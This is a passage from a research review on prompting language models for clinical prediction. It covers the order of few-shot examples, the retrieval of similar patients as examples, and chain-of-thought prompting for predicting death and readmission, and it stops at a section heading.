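The choice and order of examples tend to affect larger models somewhat less, but not reliably. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5-nano, on general tasks such as sorting news and solving maths problems. They gave each model ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Reordering a set changed accuracy almost as much as swapping in a different set, with average standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.3 points, though much of the research on prompting has focused on choosing examples.

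Among the Qwen2.5 models, the effect of order shrank from 2.2 points in the smallest to 1.2 in the largest. Among the Llama models, the largest was the most sensitive to order, at 2.8 points. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to the choice of examples. The study didn't include the leading commercial models or clinical text, so it provides no figure for a current top model reading discharge summaries.

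Model size also affects how strongly a model leans towards the most common answer among its examples. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less influenced by the majority label among four example film reviews. Larger models can still be influenced, since GPT-4o closely followed the mix of outcomes in its examples on medical images.

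Adding more examples doesn't reliably reduce the effect of their order either. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measured how much results varied across five random orders as the number of examples grew. The variation stayed low on tasks that need little reasoning, but it increased on reasoning tasks, where the examples included worked reasoning, even for a reasoning model.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to balance the examples across labels and mix the order in which the labels appear. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balanced examples for prompts that ask a model to judge answers. Tang and colleagues built their sets by taking one example from each category in turn, so that common categories didn't crowd out rare ones. They also cite research in which scattering the labels through the prompt worked better than grouping them.

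For clinical prediction, using equal numbers of examples with and without the outcome conflicts with Xu and colleagues' advice to match the base rate. A balanced prompt is still reasonable for ranking patients, or when the hospital has enough labelled cases to set its own threshold. If doctors will read the model's output as a risk, it needs checking against real outcomes whichever mix of examples the prompt uses.

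Using the same examples in the same order for every patient makes the bias they introduce more uniform but doesn't remove it. A single decision threshold can then correct for most of it. Retrieving different examples for each patient loses this advantage, because one patient's prompt may contain four deaths and the next patient's none.

A team can also search for a good order. Li, Wang and colleagues tried random orders on a labelled development set, separate from the test questions. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders got within 2% of the best accuracy any order reached on the test, and about 250 labelled cases were enough for the search. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another. Since good orders don't carry over between models either, a hospital would have to repeat the search whenever it changed the model or the task.

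With fewer labels, the team can use the base rate to choose the order instead. *In context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, a research poster, proposes choosing the order whose predictions on unlabelled cases best match the known mix of answers, which suits a hospital that knows its death rate. Lu and colleagues had proposed a related search that prefers orders for which the model uses every answer about equally often, but that is a poor target when only 16% of patients die.

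Averaging over several orders or sets of examples takes more model runs but avoids relying on one prompt. It also gives a less misleading estimate of accuracy. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, the best of five single examples raised measured accuracy by 16.1 points over zero-shot, but the average gain across all five was 5.9 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Testing every order quickly becomes impractical, because even five examples can be arranged in 120 ways. Rotating them so that each comes last once takes only five runs and evens out the influence of the final example. With complete discharge summaries, that is still about 80,000 tokens per patient. *Order Matters* (2024), a paper on models that read both images and text, describes a method that puts each example in a separate prompt, so there is no order to choose. But each prompt then shows only one answer, the set-up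 that did worse than zero-shot in Alzheimer's detection. The resulting biases can cancel out across prompts only if the full set of examples is balanced between outcomes.

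## Does showing a model similar patients improve its prediction of death?

Doctors often judge a patient's outlook by recalling similar patients. A program can imitate this by searching the hospital's records for similar patients and putting their notes and outcomes in the prompt. One study of cancer patients reported clear gains, mostly for one type of tumour. A later, larger study of different patients, with controls the first lacked, found that the examples made the model's ranking of risk slightly worse.

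### Better predictions for glioma

Anil, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dynamic Prompting for Outcome Prediction of Cancer Patients*, tested Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 503 people with breast cancer and 475 with glioma, a type of brain tumour, all from one institution. They gave the models each patient's notes from the first 180 days after diagnosis and asked whether the patient would live beyond a cut-off of five years for breast cancer or 14 months for glioma.

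For each patient, a program retrieved other patients with the most similar notes, but only two patients' full notes fitted in the prompt. In the best-performing set-up, GPT-4 Turbo first summarized every patient's notes in a fixed template, so that five patients' notes fitted. Accuracy for glioma rose by 12%, while the gains for breast cancer were under 3%.

The AUROCs, which Zhan and colleagues collected from the study's tables, are less consistent:

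| Model | Cancer | Patient's full notes alone | Five similar patients, all notes condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Breast | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Llama 3 8B | Glioma | 0.748 | 0.775 |
| Llama 3 70B | Breast | 0.765 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 70B | Glioma | 0.742 | 0.813 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and Anil and colleagues treated even that test as descriptive. They concluded that the method helps most with rare cancers and is safe to use on common ones. The evidence for its safety on common cancers is weak, since the larger model's AUROC for breast cancer fell by 0.024, although that could be chance.

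The gain for glioma is hard to interpret because the two prompts differ in several ways. Their wording differs, and in the study's code the zero-shot prompt is shorter and does not define the two permitted answers, POSITIVE and NEGATIVE. The second prompt also contains labelled examples, and any examples, even random ones, can shift a model's answers through the outcomes they display. Finally, the examples resemble the patient, and only this difference relates to learning from similar cases. In the table's comparison, the patient's own notes are also condensed in one prompt and complete in the other.

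### Five prompts that separate the changes

Zhan and colleagues aimed to measure each change separately. The original patients' records are private, so they used 14,164 records of patients with 11 types of cancer from MIMIC-IV and predicted whether each patient would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. Within that time, 2,282 died, with rates ranging from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. The researchers kept the original encoder, few-shot wording and scoring method, but had to replace the model with Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off.

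They set aside 5,666 records, with 912 deaths, for the final test. The examples came from the remaining patients with the same cancer, between 264 and 1,733 of them. Each row in this table differs from the one above it in one respect:

| Prompt | What it contains | Mean AUROC over 11 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Original zero-shot | The patient's discharge summary, with the short wording of the first study | 0.828 |
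| Matched zero-shot | The same summary, with the wording of the few-shot prompt | 0.858 |
| Random examples | Five random patients and their outcomes, then the patient | 0.809 |
| Similar examples | The five most similar patients and their outcomes, then the patient | 0.818 |
| Shuffled outcomes | The same five similar patients, with their outcomes shuffled among them | 0.825 |

The matched prompt is the few-shot prompt without the examples and the two phrases that mention them. The team calculated the difference between prompts within each cancer and averaged the 11 differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The results therefore differ a little from those calculated from the table's averages.

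Choosing similar patients as examples, instead of random ones, raised AUROC by 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.018. The team had decided before the final test to treat any difference smaller than 0.03 in either direction as no real difference, and the whole interval falls inside that range. Similar examples did better in eight of the 11 cancers, but the only clear difference was in prostate cancer, where they did worse.

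Adding examples lowered AUROC compared with the matched zero-shot prompt, by 0.034 with similar patients and 0.043 with random ones. A loss of 0.034 means the model wrongly ordered 34 more of every 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Random examples lowered AUROC in every cancer, and similar examples lowered it in every cancer except colorectal, where they made no difference.

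Changing only the wording of the prompt changed AUROC by 0.025, nearly as much as adding similar patients did. The original prompt asked the model to classify the patient's "90 day survival outlook" as POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. A patient with advanced cancer can have a poor outlook and still be likely to live another three months, so the model may have been answering a vaguer question. The matched prompt defined NEGATIVE as unlikely to survive beyond 90 days. The effect varied a lot between cancers. The clearer wording raised AUROC from 0.732 to 0.839 for pancreatic cancer but lowered it from 0.868 to 0.851 for non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

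Shuffling the outcomes among the five similar patients didn't reduce AUROC, so there is no sign that the model learned from them which kinds of record lead to death. But this test was weaker than it looks, because for 48% of the patients, all five similar patients had the same outcome, almost always survival, so shuffling didn't change the prompt.

### A better encoder, shorter notes and a larger model

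A poor choice of neighbours could explain why similarity didn't help. The original encoder placed nearly all the patients close together. In the development data, the average cosine similarity between a patient and the chosen neighbours was 0.972, but it was already 0.935 between a patient and random others. A newer encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, separated them better, at 0.789 and 0.626. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with this encoder, then with condensed notes, and then with a larger model:

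| Set-up | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original encoder | 0.858 | 0.809 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3-8B, newer encoder | 0.858 | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-8B, condensed notes | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-32B, original encoder | 0.871 | 0.855 | 0.848 |

With the newer encoder, similar patients beat random ones by 0.021 (interval 0.010 to 0.033), so similarity can help if the encoder picks up the right features. But it recovered only about half of the loss from adding random examples, and the prompt without examples was still better by 0.019.

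The test with condensed notes came closest to the original study's best set-up. Qwen3-8B rewrote each discharge summary in at most 250 words under six headings, such as treatment history and functional status. The loss from similar examples shrank to 0.007, with an interval that just reached zero. No clinician checked these condensed notes, and about 6% of them broke off before the end. In the original study, a stronger model wrote the summaries and clinicians reviewed a sample.

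In this set-up, the apparent gain from similar patients depends on the baseline. Similar patients with condensed notes scored 0.847, about 0.02 higher than the original zero-shot prompt with the full summary (0.828). That gain disappears when the zero-shot prompt explains the two possible answers.

The larger model ranked patients better with every prompt, and its ranking worsened less when examples were added. It did slightly worse with similar patients than with random ones, by 0.009, but the smaller model did better with similar patients. The difference therefore isn't good evidence that showing similar patients does harm.

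### Why accuracy rose while the ranking got worse

Similar examples raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8% but made the ranking worse. The researchers reproduced the kind of accuracy gain reported in the first study and traced it to the number of patients the model predicted would die.

Their averages imply roughly the following results for 1,000 patients, of whom 164 die. All but one of the language model's rows use a threshold of 0.5:

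| Prompt | Predicted to die | Deaths caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original zero-shot | 69% | 161 | 528 | 46.9% |
| Matched zero-shot | 36% | 136 | 221 | 75.1% |
| Random examples | 18% | 88 | 97 | 82.7% |
| Similar examples | 18% | 87 | 95 | 82.8% |
| Matched zero-shot, fitted threshold | 9% | 59 | 30 | 86.5% |
| Survival for everyone, no model | 0% | 0 | 0 | 83.6% |

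With the matched zero-shot prompt, the model predicts death more than twice as often as it occurs. Adding similar patients to the prompt removes 126 false alarms but causes the model to miss 49 more deaths. It therefore gets 77 more patients right, which raises accuracy by 7.7 points, but balanced accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.69. Random patients produce almost the same accuracy as similar ones, so the accuracy gain doesn't depend on similarity.

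Accuracy can also be improved without examples. For each cancer, the team chose the threshold that gave the matched zero-shot prompt the highest accuracy on the development patients, then applied it unchanged to the test patients. Accuracy reached 86.5% and was higher than with either kind of example in all 11 cancers. Choosing a threshold and showing examples both require labelled patients.

That threshold was 0.998 or higher in every cancer and caught only 59 of the 164 deaths, so it is unsuitable for use on a ward. The accuracy achieved with similar examples is also weak evidence that they help, since it beat predicting survival for everyone in only three of the 11 cancers. For pancreatic cancer, similar examples raised accuracy from 39.2% to 72.6%, the same as predicting survival for every patient.

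Correcting the number of predicted deaths still helps somewhat. Similar examples improved the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.144, though average death rates alone give a better score of about 0.13. The researchers also tried a correction that needs no labels, flagging any patient who scored above the average for their cancer. It left accuracy at 74.7% and still flagged 36% of patients.

A shift in the number of predicted deaths may also explain much of the accuracy gain in the original study. In that study, nearly all the predictions for glioma fell into one class when the model was given full notes and no examples. The shift can't explain the rise in AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 with the larger model, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

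### Answers that follow the deaths on display

The encoder found patients who resembled the one being assessed. Among the five neighbours, 43% had the same type of admission as the patient, compared with 24% of random patients, and 39% went on to the same kind of destination, compared with 27%. The share of the five who died also predicted death, with an AUROC of 0.72 when used as a risk score without a language model. But the language model could reach 0.86 from the patient's own summary.

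To see how the model combined these two sources, Zhan and colleagues fitted a regression for each cancer:

few-shot log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × zero-shot log-odds + β₂ × deaths among the five examples

The log-odds of death are ln(P(death) / P(survival)), which is 0 when the two are equally likely. All quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average. If the examples did not change the model's assessment of the patient's record, β₁ would be 1 and β₂ would be 0. With similar examples, β₁ was 0.55 and β₂ was 0.43.

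Take two invented patients. The zero-shot log-odds for patient A are 1.0 standard deviation above average, but none of A's five neighbours died, which is 0.6 below average. For patient B, the log-odds are only 0.2 above average, but two neighbours died, which is 1.4 above average. With the examples in the prompt, the predicted scores are:

- A: 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.43 × (−0.6) = 0.29
- B: 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.43 × 1.4 = 0.71

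The model now ranks B as the higher risk, although A's own record looked worse.

Some of the 0.43 may reflect reasonable use of evidence, since patients with sicker neighbours tend to be sicker themselves. Random examples give a cleaner test because the number of deaths among them is unrelated to the patient. With random examples, β₂ was still 0.17, so a few extra deaths drawn by chance pushed the model's answer towards death.

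In another control, on the development patients, the team gave the model five random examples for each patient, with as many deaths among them as in the five similar examples. The model ranked patients better with the random examples in all 11 cancers, by 0.019 on average. So when the number of deaths was equal, choosing similar patients didn't improve the ranking.

The researchers suggest that the model bases its answer partly on how many of the example patients died, and so gives less weight to the patient's own record. That number is noise when the examples are random patients, and when they are similar patients it is informative but less so than the record it partly replaces. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the development data, and the regression shows only associations except for the random examples.

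The weights may also be specific to this model. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), which studied decisions to approve requests under written rules, found that the facts and the recorded outcomes of similar past cases influence a model differently, and that the size of each influence varies between models.

### Better uses for the same labelled patients

A hospital that can retrieve similar patients with known outcomes could use those patients to train a conventional classifier. Zhan and colleagues did this with logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a weight and adds them up. One version took word counts from the discharge summary as its input, and another took the newer encoder's embedding:

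| Method | Labelled patients it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 5 for each prediction | 0.818 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 264 to 1,733 per cancer | 0.831 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 264 to 1,733 per cancer | 0.855 |
| Matched zero-shot prompt | None | 0.858 |
| Hidden-state probe | 8,126 across all cancers | 0.868 |

The zero-shot prompt matched the two trained classifiers without using any labels, and the prompt with similar examples did worse than both classifiers. Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage for zero-shot prompting on structured records when labels were scarce. Zero-shot GPT-4o predicted death with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.800 for the best conventional model trained on only ten examples. Conventional models with full training sets did better than the language models.

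The probe in the last row tests whether the model encodes more about a patient's risk than its answer shows. To predict the next word, a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and applies fixed weights to them to get the probability of each word. For the probe, the researchers replaced these weights with ones fitted to the recorded outcomes of thousands of patients.

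The probe outperformed the model's zero-shot answer by only 0.011, so that answer already contains most of what a simple formula can extract. On the development patients, the probe needed about 500 labelled records to match the zero-shot answer.

Adding five similar patients as examples before the record lowered the AUROC of the model's answer on the development patients from 0.846 to 0.795, but a probe fitted to the new hidden states still reached 0.845. This suggests that much of the information about risk remains in the hidden state, and that the examples mainly disrupt how the model turns it into an answer. This is not certain, because the hidden state also contains information about the examples and their outcomes.

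Adding weaker evidence doesn't have to make predictions worse. In an exploratory analysis, the team combined the zero-shot score with the word-count classifier's score, using weights fitted on the development patients, and reached a mean AUROC of 0.866, slightly above the zero-shot prompt's 0.858. A fitted formula can learn how much weight to give the weaker source, whereas nothing in a prompt sets the right weight for five similar patients.

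### Could the length of the prompt be to blame?

When the prompt includes five full discharge summaries as examples, the patient's own record is about a sixth of it, and models tend to use long inputs less reliably. Condensing the notes cut the five-example prompt from about 16,000 tokens to about 2,500, and most of the loss in performance disappeared. That is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because shorter examples might also influence the answer less.

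Prompt length can't explain everything, because the prompts with random examples were all about equally long and the model's answers still varied with the number of deaths in those examples. Separating the effect of length from the effect of the deaths shown would require padding the zero-shot prompt with several thousand tokens of text that mentions no outcomes, which Zhan and colleagues didn't do.

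The findings may also not carry over to other settings, because all the patients came from one hospital, and both models belong to one family, are small by current standards and ran with reasoning switched off. A stronger model might weight the neighbours more sensibly. The researchers made only one random draw per patient and always used five examples, so they can't say whether two or 20 would give different results.

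The team also knew all the development results when they fixed the analysis plan, and they had seen results for three cancers when they chose the 0.03 margin. But they kept the test patients' outcomes apart from the model's scores until the plan was final. The main results on the test patients closely matched those on the development patients, and they held when the team excluded patients discharged to hospice.

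### Where similar patients might still help

The balance of outcomes is one difference between the studies that could help explain why examples improved the ranking of the glioma patients but not of the Boston cancer patients. About 39% of the glioma patients lived beyond 14 months, so five neighbours would usually include both outcomes. In the Boston data, nearly half of the patients had five neighbours whose outcomes were all the same.

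Neighbours may also help more when the patient's own notes are less informative. A discharge summary can state that treatment has stopped or that the patient is going to a hospice, which makes death within 90 days very likely. Notes from the months after diagnosis are a much weaker guide to survival a year or more later. Given full notes, the original 8B model was right for 65.7% of glioma patients, and taking the majority outcome of the retrieved neighbours was right for 65%.

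*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) gives some support for this. It tested zero-shot prompts on cancer survival in two large groups of patients from several institutions. The language models predicted survival time with errors competitive with those of conventional models, but they had limited ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Examples therefore have more room to improve the ranking than in the Boston data.

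Zhan and colleagues suggest two further conditions: the examples are short, uniform and contain the facts that matter for prognosis, as in the glioma study's templates, and the outcome depends on a cut-off specific to the group. A model's training may cover which findings are bad signs in glioma but not where 14 months falls among one hospital's patients, and labelled examples can supply that information. Learning the cut-off alone, though, would mostly move every patient's score up or down, which changes accuracy more than ranking.

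Results on structured records fit the idea that examples help when the model has little information to use. Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested prompts for seven outcomes in intensive care in *REACT-LLM*. Adding examples gave the clearest gains on readmission within 30 days, where the AUROC of one Gemini model rose by 0.077. But without examples, the models ranked readmission risk at close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.52 on one of the two datasets, so even the improved scores were poor. No prompt made a language model perform as well as the trained models.

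Balanced examples didn't solve the problem in a separate study of deaths in MIMIC-IV. Hou, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, retrieved two similar patients for each patient, one who had died and one who had survived. With gpt-oss-120b, the patient's record alone gave an AUROC of 0.763. A single prompt that also contained the two similar patients and passages of medical reference text gave 0.638.

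The reference text caused most of the decline, lowering the F1 score from 58.3 to 37.7. Adding the two similar patients raised it to 52.8, still below the score with the record alone. When Hou and colleagues dropped the reference text, had separate runs of the model compare the patient with each similar patient, and combined the comparisons in a final run, AUROC recovered to 0.741. They had no random examples as a control, so their study can't show how much similarity itself contributed.

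### Four checks for future studies

Zhan and colleagues ask anyone who tests similar patients in a prompt to include four things:

- **Random examples.** A second prompt should show the same number of random patients in the same format, so that any remaining difference comes from similarity.
- **Matched wording.** The zero-shot prompt should use the same wording as the few-shot prompt, apart from the references to examples.
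- **A measure without a threshold.** A study should report AUROC or something similar alongside accuracy, together with the share of patients predicted to have the outcome and the accuracy of always giving the commoner answer.
- **A fitted threshold.** The zero-shot prompt should also have its threshold set on separate labelled patients, to show how much of any accuracy gain a simple adjustment can deliver.

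The first three need no extra patients. Anil and colleagues reported AUROC, but they did not test random examples, and their zero-shot prompt was worded differently. They could test whether choosing similar patients as examples helped with glioma by running two more prompts on the same 475 patients.

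## Does asking for step-by-step reasoning help?

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning about a case before it answers. Unlike few-shot examples, which add other patients' cases to the prompt, it adds no new information. Written reasoning gave GPT-4 the largest single gain in Medprompt's ablation on exam questions, but asking for it has lowered most models' scores on clinical text by a few points. In predictions of death and readmission, its clearest effect has been on how often the model answers Yes.

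### Why writing it out could help or hurt

A model that answers in one word has to work out the answer from the record in a single pass. If the question takes several steps, writing them down adds the intermediate results to the text the model reads. Suppose the invented cancer patient weighs 58 kg after losing 7 kg, and the question is whether she has lost more than 10% of her body weight. The model has to add 7 to 58 and divide 7 by 65, which gives 10.8%. Once it has written "10.8%", it only has to compare that with 10%.

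Writing out the steps also lets an early mistake affect the final answer. If each step had a 95% chance of being right and any wrong step made the answer wrong, the answer would be right about 77% of the time after five steps and 60% after ten. A model may add a fact that is common in such patients but missing from the record, such as fluid in the abdomen, and then count it as a sign that death is near. The more it writes, the more its answer rests on its own summary rather than on the record. Many extraction questions have no steps to write out. For example, a single line may show whether a summary lists a blood thinner.

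On general tests, step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three open models and found that written reasoning added about 60 points on two sets of maths problems, 3.2 points on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 1.4 points on school science questions. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that an earlier analysis of more than 100 papers found the same pattern.

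*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) includes a general test that comes closer to reading a patient's record, with questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The median gain from step-by-step reasoning on these questions was only 0.7 points, so having several facts to combine may not be enough for written reasoning to help.

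### Ninety-five models, with and without reasoning

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes from the group that built BRIDGE, the benchmark of 87 clinical text tasks. It tested the benchmark's 95 models on the same tasks and cases under two prompts. One prompt forbade any explanation, and the other told the model to "solve it in a step-by-step fashion" and to give a detailed analysis before the result. Only the final answer was scored.

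With the step-by-step prompt, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. The other 13 gained 0.1 to 2.2 points, and 10 of them gained less than 1 point.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −3.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 37.2 | 32.1 | −5.1 |
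| Qwen3-4B, July 2025 version | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 29.4 | +0.4 |

GPT-4o's loss is much larger than the margin of error on each score, which is about ±0.8 points. On the same tasks, adding five random examples to the prompt had raised its score by 8.4 points.

With chain-of-thought, stronger models lost a smaller share of their score than weaker models but more points. The top fifth lost 5.8%, or about 2.4 points on average, while the bottom fifth lost 9.9%, or about 1.7 points, because their scores were lower to begin with. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models withstand chain-of-thought better therefore holds only for relative losses.

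To test whether the wording of the request explained the result, the team wrote four more pairs of prompts, one of which asked the model to reason "like a clinical expert", and tried them on four models. The plain prompt did better in all 16 comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. But none of the prompts laid out steps for the particular task or included examples with worked reasoning, and GPT-4's gain on exams came from such examples.

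A larger problem is the score itself, which averages accuracy, F1 and the word overlap between an answer and a reference text, so a fall of 3.5 points doesn't mean 3.5 more wrong answers per hundred. Part of the fall may come from formatting, because a model that writes at length has more chances to depart from the required form. For one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave readable answers more than 90% of the time with the step-by-step prompt, which suggests that some models did not.

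Khalid and colleagues had models decide whether research abstracts linked a pathogen to a disease. Asking for reasoning raised the share of unreadable answers from Qwen2.5-72B from 1.1% to 25.8%. Sometimes the model wrote a computer program instead of an answer.

### Does longer reasoning make answers worse?

For four models, Wu and colleagues counted the words of reasoning in each answer, sorted each task's cases into ten equal groups by that count, and compared the two prompts within each group. GPT-4o's loss from reasoning grew from roughly 5% in the groups with short reasoning to 15% in those with long reasoning. For MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%.

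The largest losses may come with the longest reasoning because of how difficult the cases are. The team compared both prompts on the same cases, which accounts for hard cases lowering the score with either prompt, but reasoning could still do the most damage on hard cases. Hard cases also draw out longer reasoning, so this pattern would appear even if the length itself were harmless. Ariel and colleagues found that models were more likely to write at length on harder questions even when asked for the answer alone. Each 10-point rise in the difficulty of a maths question raised the odds of a long answer by 11%. To find out whether length itself does harm, an experimenter would have to control it, for example by cutting the same reasoning short at different points.

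The BRIDGE paper by Wu and colleagues seems to show the opposite. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters released since the start of 2025, those that wrote more under the step-by-step prompt classified clinical text more accurately, both in English and in other languages.

Both results can be true, because one compares cases within a model and the other compares models. A model writes longer reasoning on cases that are harder for it. The models that write long reasoning are those trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, and they may be better for other reasons as well. The comparison across models also doesn't show how well each would have done without being asked to reason step by step. With the plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b, which also writes long reasoning, had the highest classification score of all 95 models, at 70.9.

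### What the reasoning got wrong

To see whether the reasoning stuck to the record, Wu and colleagues used cTAKES, a program that finds medical terms in text and maps synonyms to the same code. They compared the set of concepts in the note with the set in the reasoning, using two measures:

overlap = concepts in both / concepts in either

coverage = concepts in both / concepts in the note

Suppose the cancer patient's note contains five concepts: pancreatic cancer, liver metastases, jaundice, a blocked stent and low albumin. The reasoning mentions the cancer, the jaundice and fluid in the abdomen, which isn't in the note. The two texts share two of six distinct concepts, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The reasoning includes two of the note's five concepts, so the coverage is 2/5, or 0.40.

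Cases with higher overlap or coverage had higher scores, and their scores fell less when the model was asked to reason. Scores with the plain prompt also rose with overlap, so some of these cases were easier. A short note, for instance, is easier both to cover and to understand. This pattern is therefore not enough to conclude that a prompt should make the model stay close to the note.

The team also compared the words in reasoning that led to right and wrong answers, excluding words that appeared in the note. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count were more common before wrong answers, while names of diseases and treatments were more common before right ones. Since those numbers weren't in the note, the model must have calculated them, recalled them from training (a normal range, for example) or made them up. The comparison pools all the tasks, so the pattern may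 be partly due to questions about measurements being harder.

OpenAI's o3 model graded the reasoning of four models on three hospital tasks, one predicting death and two making a diagnosis. It flagged unsupported or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's answers, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. These three left out important facts in 1.7% to 3.0% of answers, but MeLLaMA-70B did so in 87.8%, and its reasoning was incomplete in 96.8%.

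A clinician checked a random 200 cases and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 had reported of each type. The clinician also found cases where a model had treated a past illness as a current one. The agreement rate covers only errors that o3 reported, so it doesn't measure how many o3 missed. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested another AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 142 answers that people had confirmed to be clinically wrong, and it approved 47.9% of them.

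### Predicting death and readmission

Most of BRIDGE concerns what a text already contains, not future events. In *ReMedi*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on predicting future events from MIMIC-IV hospital records. The model predicted whether a patient would die during the next hospital visit and whether the patient would return within 15 days of discharge. It answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning. In the paper's results table, reasoning raised accuracy on death from 49.3% to 68.0% but lowered accuracy on readmission from 62.8% to 50.3%.

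The table almost certainly contains a mistake. Accuracy depends on sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients who have the outcome, so anyone with the first three can work out the fourth:

share = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

For death without reasoning, the printed figures give (49.3 − 0.8) / (99.6 − 0.8), so 49% of the test patients died. With reasoning they give (68.0 − 58.9) / (83.5 − 58.9), or 37%. The share can't change with the prompt if the test patients are the same. For readmission, the figures imply 38% without reasoning and 49% with it, and Cao and colleagues built that dataset so that half the patients were readmitted. The two results without reasoning seem to have changed places. The table below puts them back and adds the balanced accuracy:

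| Outcome | Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Direct answer | 94.1% | 44.0% | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Death | Reasoning | 83.5% | 58.9% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Death | Reasoning and examples | 82.7% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 73.6% |
| Readmission | Direct answer | 99.6% | 0.8% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Readmission | Reasoning | 99.2% | 3.1% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
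| Readmission | Reasoning and examples | 99.2% | 2.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

On this reading, reasoning made the model less likely to predict death. Among 1,000 patients, about 375 of whom die, it would flag 570 with reasoning and 703 without. That removes 93 false alarms but misses 40 more deaths, so accuracy rises by about five points and balanced accuracy by two. With roughly 1,000 test patients, the two-point gain could be due to chance.

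For readmission, the model flagged almost every patient whether it reasoned or not. Even if the printed table were right, its swings in accuracy would also come from this over-flagging, since both scores near 50% are from prompts that flagged nearly everyone.

When they reasoned about readmission, three other models also flagged 97% to 99% of the patients who returned and nearly all of those who didn't. Cao and colleagues describe a patient with asthma who had just had an appendix removed. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, wrote that asthma and recent surgery could each lead to readmission, and predicted that the patient would return. The patient didn't. Hospital records mostly list problems, so a model that searches one for reasons to predict readmission will usually find some.

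Reasoning helped more with length of stay, where the model chose among four categories of equal size. Gemini's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 41.5%, while guessing would be right 25% of the time on average.

Two other studies also allow a comparison of sensitivity and specificity with and without the request. Kuo and colleagues predicted death after bleeding in the brain, and Khalid and colleagues sorted abstracts:

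| Task and model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.965 → 0.895 | 0.560 → 0.649 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
| Abstracts, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.56 → 0.26 | 0.76 → 0.62 |
| Abstracts, Mistral-Small | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.48 | 0.81 → 0.70 |
| Abstracts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 0.97 → 0.82 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.73 |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-5.3 Instant predict death less often, as it did with Gemini. Among the 435 patients, the model raised about 30 fewer false alarms and missed six more deaths, while the AUROC barely changed. When all the examples in the prompt were patients who had died, which pushed the model towards predicting death, reasoning cut the number of flagged patients from about 301 to about 192.

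On the abstracts, the two general models did the opposite and reported links that weren't there. Perhaps writing about a pathogen and a disease that appear in the same abstract makes a connection between them look plausible. A team can't know beforehand whether asking for reasoning will raise or lower the number of patients a model flags.

Some prompts include warnings meant to keep risk predictions low. In Hou and colleagues' study, the step-by-step prompt for predicting death includes the warning "Mortality is rare" and reserves high probabilities for strong evidence, while the readmission prompt is worded neutrally. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instructs the model to predict no readmission unless the evidence of high risk is overwhelming.

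A sentence like this acts as a verbal threshold, and its effect is hard to predict. A numerical threshold fitted to labelled patients is easier to control, but it needs finely graded scores, which models tend not to produce when they reason step by step.

### Does the request matter if the model reasons anyway?

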